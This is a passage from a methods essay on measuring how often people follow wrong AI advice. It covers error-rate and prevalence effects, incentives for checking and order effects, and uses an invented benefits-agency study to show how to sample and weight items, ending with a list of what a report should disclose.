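Whether the error rate changes behaviour should therefore depend on what people find out about it. The hotel-review experiment gave no feedback, so participants could learn the AI's error rate only from the errors they noticed. The same is true of many chatbot users, who take every error they miss for a right answer. In the invented example, people without feedback would notice 18 errors per 100 items when the AI is wrong 40% of the time (45% of 40), but only one when it is wrong 5% of the time (20% of 5). An eightfold drop in the error rate would therefore look to them like an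 18-fold drop.

#### Mixed results from radiology

Varying prevalence has had less consistent effects in laboratory studies of radiologists. Caruso and colleagues describe the early findings, including those of Gur and colleagues (2003), as mixed on whether prevalence changes what radiologists can detect or only how readily they report it.

*The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* (Reed, Ryan and colleagues, 2011) tested 22 experienced radiologists on the same 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, but gave them different information about how many abnormal X-rays to expect. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, the researchers found no evidence that these expectations affected the radiologists' skill. Reed and colleagues suggested that, if expectations matter little, laboratory studies could include as many abnormal cases as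 they need for statistical power.

There are three reasons to be cautious about this suggestion. First, expectations did affect how long radiologists looked. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* used the timings from this study and a similar one by the same group. On normal X-rays, radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds per image when they expected 30% to be abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 73%. Second, 30% is far higher than the rate of abnormal cases in cancer screening, so the null result is weak evidence about what happens when abnormal cases are rare. Third, this study used a method designed to measure skill separately from the criterion, so its null result is compatible with the visual-search findings, in which mainly the criterion changed.

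### Does the effect extend to AI advice?

Checking advice differs from visual search because the AI has already proposed an answer, which the person can simply accept. Some evidence on how error rates affect checking comes from older kinds of automation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable, although they always did worse than people who did the task by hand.

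For AI advice, the best-known example is an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the management professor Ethan Mollick, who says that recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, summarises the risk as "falling asleep at the wheel". If Mollick's account is right, the recruiters' inattention harmed their decisions more than the AI's better advice improved them. This effect is stronger than the one in the invented example, where people still accept far fewer errors when the AI is more accurate. But worse decisions overall don't show what share of the AI's errors the recruiters accepted.

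It is also unclear whether people's attention drifts when a system is reliable. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering in an experiment with 60 people. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested the same idea with people supervising an automated system and found that their minds wandered just as much when the system was less reliable. But that study had only 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a difference.

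### Paying people to keep checking

People may also stop checking because it isn't worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that motivating people to oversee an AI becomes more expensive as the AI improves. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative calls this a contracting paradox.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that checking an answer costs a reviewer ten cents' worth of effort and catches 80% of errors. Her employer can't see whether she checks. If an error gets through, the employer finds out and withholds her pay for that item, but can't punish her further. If *e* is the AI's error rate and *w* is her pay per item, checking reduces her expected loss by 0.8*ew*, so it is worthwhile only if

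*w* > $0.10 / (0.8*e*)

When the AI is wrong 40% of the time, she needs about 31 cents per item. At 5% she needs $2.50, and at 1% she needs $12.50. The employer pays this for nearly every item, including all those the AI got right.

An employer may therefore accept the AI's errors, delay using the AI, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. According to the Wharton summary, oversight is cheaper if people can predict where the AI will fail, because they can then check only those answers. The example assumes people check only because they are paid to. A doctor has other reasons to be careful, but according to the summary, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when an AI rarely fails.

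The same arithmetic applies to participants in experiments. In the hotel-review study, each right answer earned 12 cents. For someone who would otherwise accept the advice, a check that catches 80% of errors is worth 4.8 cents per review if the AI is wrong half the time, but only about half a cent if it is wrong 5% of the time. An experimenter who lowers the error rate without changing the bonus therefore also lowers the reward for checking. In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, people over-relied less when a right answer paid more. The smaller reward is realistic only if people have as little to gain from checking in actual use.

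### Effects of order and length

Over-reliance can also change during an experiment even when the error rate stays the same. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) noted that many studies reporting over-reliance gave people between 20 and 50 tasks in a row, and suspected that participants became complacent. They asked 47 participants to read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation from five options, with a statistical model's prediction shown above the text. The model was wrong exactly once in every block of five biographies.

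Among people who did everything in one session, the estimated over-reliance rate rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, and the time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Other participants did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. The researchers expected this to reduce over-reliance, but a comparison of participants' averages found no clear difference. Their trend analysis suggested that people with several sessions over-relied more, but it treated each block's average as a separate observation and so ignored differences between individuals. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so splitting the series may not have made it less tiring.

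This leaves two explanations for the rise. If people were tired or bored, the over-reliance may be a product of the experiment. If they gradually came to trust the AI, the rate could be even higher among people who use it every day. A similar question arises in radiology, where *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* examined a decline in detection during studies with extra abnormal cases. Researchers quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* expect such a decline to be larger in clinics if it comes from fading vigilance or from prevalence. If readers were only adapting to the test set, the decline won't occur in clinics.

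Seeing how their work performed can also make people more careful. In the programming study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three solutions before giving them three more tasks. Participants caught 28% of silent defects before seeing these results and 51% afterwards. Since everyone saw the results, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Order matters especially when an experimenter compares error rates. To see four errors, a participant needs about ten items if the AI is wrong 40% of the time and 80 if it is wrong 5% of the time. The average error comes about 35 items later in the longer series. If over-reliance rises as quickly as it did for Zhang and colleagues, the delay alone would add about ten percentage points to over-reliance in the longer series, which the experimenter could mistake for an effect of errors being rarer.

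### A direct test

To avoid this confusion, an experimenter can give two groups equally long series of items, with the same wrong advice at the same positions late in the series. Only the advice on the other items differs, so that one group sees the AI fail 40% of the time and the other 5%. If the groups accept the shared errors at rates that differ by more than chance would explain, the error rate has changed their behaviour. Some shared items should come with correct advice, to show whether the groups differ in their criterion or in their sensitivity. The feedback should match what people get in actual use.

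If each participant sees one shared error, about 54 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in acceptance rates as large as 55% versus 80%. Detecting 55% versus 65% takes about 376 per group. Different participants should see different shared errors, because otherwise the result describes only one error. If the groups accept the shared errors about equally often, and the study is large enough to rule out a difference that would matter, the experimenter can keep using extra errors and reweight the result. Otherwise, the experimenter needs a design that keeps errors rare.

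## Building a sample that can speak for deployment

To estimate how much harm an AI system does in ordinary use, an experimenter should show each participant errors about as rarely as users encounter them, but the study as a whole must include enough different errors to represent the ones the system makes. The experimenter can do both by showing different errors to different participants.

Suppose a national benefits agency has given its caseworkers an AI assistant that answers questions about benefit rules, and wants to know how often they follow the assistant's wrong answers. All figures for this agency are invented.

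### Naming the population and the model version

The agency first has to decide which uses the result should cover. It might choose all questions caseworkers asked between January and March, and the answers they received. Each question counts once, so caseworkers who ask many questions influence the result more than those who ask few.

The definition must also name the version of the AI model, the instructions the agency gave it and the documents it could search, because changing any of these can change the answers.

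### Listing real uses

Next, the agency needs a list of these questions and answers. Suppose its records contain 200,000 question-answer pairs, and it draws 5,000 at random. It keeps the earlier turns of each conversation, because a follow-up question may make no sense alone. It also uses the saved answers, since the model might answer differently if someone asked again.

Staff then remove clients' personal details and count the questions they drop because the client would still be identifiable. An agency without such records could ask a random sample of caseworkers to save their questions for two weeks. Either list covers only what people now choose to ask, so it can't represent the cases a future product would see if it commented on every one.

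### Establishing correct answers

Two specialists in benefit law answer each question before they see the AI's answer, because a convincing mistake could mislead them too. A third specialist settles disagreements. If nobody can settle a question, the agency puts it in a separate group and reports how large that group is.

Apparent AI errors need a second check, because the label may be wrong instead. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used about 42,000 statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia and labelled true or false. When they reviewed 50 randomly chosen statements, they disagreed with three labels and found too little information to judge three more. They later reviewed 20 statements that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, seemed to get wrong. The label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of these, a much higher rate than in the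 random sample.

If each question takes 20 minutes, 5,000 questions take one specialist about a year. Screening the answers first can save much of this work. Suppose another AI model flags 600 answers as doubtful, and specialists check all of these plus a random tenth of the other 4,400. They find 200 errors among the flagged answers and five among the 440 others. Each of those five represents ten errors among the unflagged answers, so the estimated total is 250 errors, after 1,040 checks instead of 5,000.

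The disadvantage is that the errors the screening missed are probably the most convincing, and the agency has only five examples of them. Their true number could plausibly be anywhere from under 20 to over 110. The agency in this example therefore pays for all 5,000 checks and finds 250 errors, an error rate of 5%.

### Sorting the items

The agency sorts the items by whether the AI was right, then sorts the errors by how serious they are and how easy they are to detect. A wrong form number may delay a client by a day, while an out-of-date income limit may cost a family a month's payments. An answer that contradicts itself is easier to catch than an income limit that was correct until last year.

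This sorting has to happen before the experiment. If the experimenter classed as subtle whichever errors participants followed, participants would follow subtle errors by definition. The agency could give the wrong answers, mixed with right ones, to a few caseworkers who won't take part in the study, then class an error as obvious if most of them find it and subtle if most don't. Suppose this gives 200 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones.

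Sorting items poorly makes the weighted result less precise, but it will still be right on average if the experimenter knows the chance each item had of entering the study. Using many groups can cause more trouble, because three levels of seriousness and three of difficulty make nine groups, and some may contain only two or three errors.

### Drawing items with known probabilities

If the agency drew 40 of its 5,000 items at random and showed them to everyone, the sample would contain only two errors on average. It would have a 13% chance of containing no errors (0.95⁴⁰) and a 67% chance of containing no subtle ones. A participant would need to see about 2,000 items to encounter 100 errors.

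Drawing from each group separately is more efficient. The agency takes all 50 subtle errors and draws 50 of the 200 obvious ones at random, so every subtle error is included and every obvious error has a one in four chance. Weights based on these probabilities can later correct the result. If a researcher instead picked the 50 most interesting obvious errors, nobody could say what chance the others had, so no weight could make the selection representative.

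### Why many participants cannot replace many items

People differ in how readily they follow wrong advice, and errors differ in how often people follow them. The average over-reliance rate in a study is therefore uncertain for both reasons. If every participant judges the same number of errors and every error has the same number of judges, the variance of the average is

Var = σ²ₚ / *P* + σ²ᵢ / *I* + σ²ᵣ / *N*

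where *P* is the number of participants, *I* the number of different errors and *N* the number of judgments of errors. The three variances in the numerators describe differences between people, differences between errors, and everything else, such as how a particular person responds to a particular error. When everyone judges every error, *N* equals *P* times *I*. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error.

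Adding participants shrinks the first and third terms but not the second. If over-reliance varies between errors with a standard deviation of 0.20, four errors leave a standard error of at least 10 percentage points. With 100 errors, that minimum falls to 0.20/√100 = 0.02, or 2 points. The table assumes that over-reliance also varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.20 and averages 50%, which makes the remaining variance 0.17.

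| Design | Participants | Different errors | Judgments of errors | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges the same four errors | 100 | 4 | 400 | 10.4 |
| Everyone judges the same four errors | 600 | 4 | 2,400 | 10.1 |
| Everyone judges the same four errors | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 | 10.0 |
| Each person judges one error, six people per error | 600 | 100 | 600 | 2.7 |

The last design needs only a quarter as many judgments of errors as the second, but its result is almost four times as precise.

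Herbert Clark raised this problem in 1973 for experiments that use words as their material. In a paper on implicit measures, Wolsiefer explains that if researchers ignore the differences between items, their results apply to new participants only if those participants see the same items. Researchers can avoid this by using a statistical model that treats both people and items as samples, which statisticians call random factors. Yet according to *The generalizability crisis*, Tal Yarkoni's critique of psychology, few psychologists treat items this way, and ignoring such variation can greatly increase false positives.

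*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) cites one area of research in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 items. It also shows that a small set of items limits the chance of detecting a real difference, however many people take part. Suppose an experiment compares two interfaces using different items for each, as happens when two AI models make different mistakes. If there are eight items in all, and differences between items account for 30% of the variation in answers, a study with unlimited participants would detect a medium-sized effect only about 20% of the time. With 32 items, it would do so about 70% of the time.

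Experimenters can raise this limit by using the same items for both interfaces. Differences in difficulty between items then no longer matter, but an interface may still help more with some items than with others. Experimenters can also make the items more alike, for instance by editing all the AI's answers to the same length, but then the result applies only to answers edited that way.

For a given number of responses per person, Judd and colleagues recommend giving each participant different items whenever enough items are available. If 30 people give 15 responses each, the study could show everyone the same 15 items or use 450 items, with no overlap between participants. As a compromise, the experimenter could split participants into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 items, 45 in total.

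Researchers can also apply this reasoning to existing data. When Riedl and Weidmann reanalyzed the law-school questions, they treated the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong as separate samples, which kept the AI's accuracy at the level the original experimenters had chosen. The advantage of people with AI was uncertain on those questions, but on two sets of 50 reviews from the same experiment, people with AI still did better than either people alone or the AI alone, by 3.6 and 4.8 points.

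#### Do the items have to be random?

*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that an analysis can treat items as a sample if the researcher could have chosen others, even if the items weren't drawn at random. This rule is sensible for calculating a margin of error, but the margin then describes how the result would vary if the researcher chose items again in the same way. Connecting the result to deployment requires drawing the items from a list of real uses, with a known probability of selecting each one.

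For the same reason, repeating a study with its original items is a weak test. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using a new set of comparable items, often larger than the original set. A result from a reliance study with four AI errors could replicate many times with new participants and still not hold for four different errors.

### Keeping errors rare for each person

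The agency recruits 600 caseworkers and gives each of them 20 items. Of the 12,000 judgments, 600 concern AI errors, so each person sees one error on average and the error rate is 5%, as in ordinary use. Each of the 100 errors goes to six people. The other 11,400 judgments concern right answers. If six people also judge each right answer, the study needs 1,900 of those the specialists have already checked.

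The agency places the errors at random among the participants and positions. About 215 caseworkers will see no error, and some will see two or more. Giving everyone exactly one error would lower the standard error slightly, from about 2.9 to 2.7 points, but participants who found it and guessed the rule could safely accept everything afterwards. The answers of caseworkers who see no errors are still useful because they show how often caseworkers reject good advice.

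This design avoids the risk that frequent errors make people unusually watchful. But six judgments are far too few to learn much about any single error, and the design can't show how people respond to a second or third mistake, because most never see one.

The study can also compare two interfaces. The agency would assign 300 caseworkers to each interface and show every error to three people in each group. If the better interface helped about equally with all errors, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points in over-reliance. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many people.

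An estimate of harm also requires a group that answers the same questions without the AI.

### Giving the items to suitable users

A question about housing benefit should go to a caseworker who handles housing benefit. A pensions caseworker would know less about the subject than real users and might follow wrong advice more often. Within each subject, the agency assigns questions at random, but never to the person who asked them.

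People who volunteer may also trust AI more than their colleagues do. On two of the three tasks in the data that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed, people differed nearly as much in their readiness to follow the AI as in their own judgment. If an average participant got half of the law-school questions right despite wrong advice, someone one standard deviation more willing to follow the AI would get only about a third right. A sample of enthusiastic users could therefore produce a much higher over-reliance rate than a sample of typical users.

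The agency can correct for differences it can measure. If experienced caseworkers ask 70% of the questions in the records but make up only 40% of the participants, the agency should give their answers more weight. It can't do this for enthusiasm unless it knows how enthusiastic the caseworkers who didn't take part are.

### Reweighting the result

Suppose participants follow 30% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones. The study contains 50 of each, so the average over-reliance rate in the sample is 55%. But 80% of the errors in the records are obvious. If *W*ₖ is the share of real errors that are of kind *k*, and *r*ₖ the over-reliance rate on that kind, the weighted rate is

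*r* = Σ *W*ₖ *r*ₖ = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.40

The sampling probabilities give the same answer. Each obvious error had a one in four chance of entering the study, so it counts as four errors, while each subtle error counts as one.

| Per 1,000 answers in use | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Over-reliance rate | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Errors followed | 12 | 8 | 20 |

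Without the weights, the agency would have expected caseworkers to follow 27.5 errors per 1,000 answers instead of 20.

The weights are estimates. The specialists found 50 subtle errors among 250, so the true share of subtle errors could plausibly be between 15% and 25%. That uncertainty alone would put the weighted over-reliance rate between 37.5% and 42.5%.

#### When it pays to include more of the rare errors

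If the agency cared only about the overall over-reliance rate, it would do better to sample errors in their real proportions, with 80 obvious and 20 subtle ones. Including more subtle errors makes sense if they matter more. Suppose following an obvious error costs a client $20 on average, and following a subtle one costs $200. Per 1,000 answers, the 12 obvious errors that are followed then cost clients 12 × $20 = $240, and the 8 subtle errors that are followed cost them 8 × $200 = $1,600. The subtle errors cause 87% of the cost, although they are only a fifth of all errors.

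The next table compares the two samples' standard errors, assuming a standard deviation of 10 points among errors of the same kind.

| Standard error of | 50 obvious and 50 subtle errors | 80 obvious and 20 subtle errors |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance on all errors | 2.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Over-reliance on subtle errors | 2.6 points | 4.2 points |
| Cost to clients per 1,000 answers | $58 | $86 |

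The equal sample gives a slightly worse estimate of the overall rate but a much better estimate of the cost. Participants also see fewer obvious errors than users do, so someone who notices mainly obvious errors might trust the AI a little more in the study than at work.

### Predicting other designs from people's responses

Agarwal and colleagues measure how people respond to each signal the AI can give, instead of imitating one deployment. They then calculate how people would perform under other arrangements. Their method suits systems that state a probability, such as a fact-checker that rates a statement as 70% likely to be true. The ratings must be calibrated, meaning that 70% of the statements with that rating are true.

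Let *V*(*x*) be the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the rating *x*, and let *g*(*x*) be the share of statements with that rating. People's expected accuracy is then

*A* = Σ *g*(*x*) *V*(*x*)

The experimenter estimates *V* once. If a new AI model gives different ratings, only *g* changes. The invented figures below group statements by the AI's confidence in the answer it rates more likely.

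| AI's confidence | People's accuracy, *V* | Share of statements, old model | Share of statements, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 62% | 40% | 10% |
| 75% | 72% | 40% | 30% |
| 95% | 85% | 20% | 60% |

With the old model, people would be right 0.4 × 62 + 0.4 × 72 + 0.2 × 85 = 70.6% of the time. With the new one, the same calculation gives 78.8%. The new model alone would be right 85% of the time, so people would do better to copy it.

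#### What the method assumes

The main assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI gives them. "70% likely to be true" must therefore have the same effect as any other wording that conveys the same information. If the display groups several ratings together, only their average can affect accuracy. A label of 70% must have the same effect whether the AI rated all of the statements at 70% or half of them at 50% and half at 90%.

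This holds even if people aren't rational, as long as they respond to a given rating in the same way under every arrangement. For example, they may give the AI's rating too little weight, or check less when the AI expresses high confidence.

The assumption can fail when people and the AI have the same information. In the extreme case, a person has all the information the AI has. If the label is 50% because that information gives no indication of whether the statements are true, she can only guess and is right half the time. But if the label is 50% because it covers a mixture of statements that the information shows to be true and statements it shows to be false, she can tell them apart and is always right.

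#### The fact-checking test

In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in two stages. In the first, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements drawn at random, with a rating from GPT-4o beside each one. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for every correct answer plus a chance to win $20. They gave about 45,000 judgments on a pool of about 42,000 statements, so the result didn't depend on a handful of items.

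People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but the gap between them was much larger at some AI ratings. When the AI rated a statement at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When its rating was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in what they had found out themselves, and much less to distrust of the AI.

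From these results, they predicted people's accuracy under five arrangements. Another 2,000 people then tried all five, judging eight statements under each.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People see the AI's rating | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People see one of three ratings (low, middling or high) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People see no rating for individual statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |
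| The AI decides when it is sure, and people see its rating otherwise | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| The AI decides when it is sure, and people see no individual rating otherwise | 74.8% | 74.7% |

No prediction was off by more than 1.6 points, and the method ranked the main options correctly. In the last two arrangements, however, the AI decided about half or more of the statements by itself. Its accuracy on those was already known, so people's behaviour could cause less error in the prediction.

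The method did worse at predicting how much seeing the AI's ratings improves people's accuracy, which is what an agency deciding whether to buy an AI would care about. It implied a gain of 6.2 points, but the actual gain was 3.5. One reason is that the statements on which the AI was confident were also somewhat easier for people, so people did better without ratings than the method predicted. People who saw the ratings also did slightly worse in the second stage than in the first, perhaps because they had more statements to judge and worked faster.

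The fact-checking experiment measured accuracy, which combines over-reliance and under-reliance. To predict over-reliance, an experimenter would have to estimate, for each rating, how often people follow the AI when it is wrong. Chatbots usually give no calibrated rating, so the closest equivalent is to measure over-reliance for each kind of error, as the benefits agency does, and weight the results by how common each kind is in each new deployment.

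### What weighting cannot repair

#### Errors that nobody recognised

If the specialists mistake a wrong answer for a right one, it never enters the group of errors, so weighting can't account for it. Suppose they found 250 errors and missed another 50, and caseworkers follow 40% of the found errors and 90% of the missed ones. The true over-reliance rate is then (250 × 0.40 + 50 × 0.90)/300, or about 48% instead of 40%, and the number of errors followed per 5,000 answers rises from 100 to 145.

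The missed errors also distort the under-reliance rate, because a caseworker who rightly rejects one is counted as rejecting good advice. The agency can estimate how many errors it missed by giving other specialists more time and better sources to recheck a random sample of the answers marked as right, though this will still miss errors that no specialist can recognise.

#### Uses missing from the list

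Some caseworkers may put sensitive questions to a chatbot on their own phones, and the agency's records don't include these questions. The agency can't assume that caseworkers treat these answers the same way as recorded ones, but it can calculate how much the unrecorded uses could change the overall over-reliance rate. If 15% of all AI errors occur in unrecorded uses, the overall rate must lie between 34%, if caseworkers follow none of those errors, and 49%, if they follow all of them. To narrow this range, the agency would have to survey caseworkers or collect some of the missing questions.

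#### Laboratory stakes and fixed answers

In the study, following a wrong answer costs a participant a small bonus at most. At work, it may harm a client and lead to a complaint, so caseworkers have a reason to check more carefully. But they also have less time and more to think about, so over-reliance could be higher or lower than in the study.

The agency can check for a large difference from the study's 40% by tracing what caseworkers did after a sample of the errors in its records. If it traced 60 wrong answers, chosen to match the real mix of obvious and subtle errors, and caseworkers had acted on 40 of them, the rate would be 67%, plus or minus about 12 points, and the study's figure would clearly be too low. If they had acted on 27 (45%), the difference could easily be due to chance.

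Participants in the study also see a finished answer, whereas real users can ask the AI to explain or reconsider. Some evidence suggests that this matters. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who saw fixed advice did worse than people without AI on all 23 questions the AI got wrong. They also analysed data from 667 people who discussed maths, physics and moral reasoning questions with one of two chatbots. These people did better with the chatbot than they had alone, even on questions it usually got wrong when tested alone.

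The two results are not strictly comparable, because the tasks and AI systems differed and a chatbot that usually gets a question wrong may still have answered it correctly in some conversations. But the results still give the agency a reason to let some participants continue the conversation and to compare them with those who can't.

#### Later versions of the model

Weights from one version describe that version's errors. When the supplier releases a new version, the agency can update the weights by counting the errors of each kind in a sample of the new version's answers. If caseworkers treat each kind of error as before, the agency does not need to repeat the experiment. Suppose the new version is wrong only 2% of the time, but half of its errors are subtle. The over-reliance rate rises from 40% to 55%, while the number of errors followed per 1,000 answers falls from 20 to 11.

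Agarwal and colleagues made a similar calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. They predicted that people who saw its ratings would be right 83.0% of the time. If people decided only the 14% of statements on which the AI was least sure, and the AI decided the rest, accuracy would be 86.7%, hardly better than the AI alone. They didn't test these predictions on people. The calculation assumes that people respond to a rating from a newer model just as participants in 2024 responded to one from GPT-4o.

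It may also fail if the new model makes a kind of error that the old one never made. The agency has no over-reliance rate for such errors and would need a small new experiment to measure it.

### What a report must disclose

Readers can judge how far a result reaches, and recalculate it for other conditions, if the report gives the following:

- the target population, its unit and dates, and the exact version and settings of the AI
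- the source of the items, and any known uses that are missing from it
- how experts established the correct answers, how often they disagreed and what any rechecks found
- the number of different AI-right and AI-wrong items in each group, and how many people judged each item
- the chance that an item from each group had of entering the study, and the weights
- the AI's error rate in use and in the study, what participants knew about it and what feedback they received
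- who the participants were, how they compare with real users and what they stood to gain or lose
- unaided accuracy, separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong
- over-reliance and under-reliance for each group of items, before and after weighting, with margins of error that treat both people and items as samples
- the items and the AI's answers themselves, as far as privacy allows
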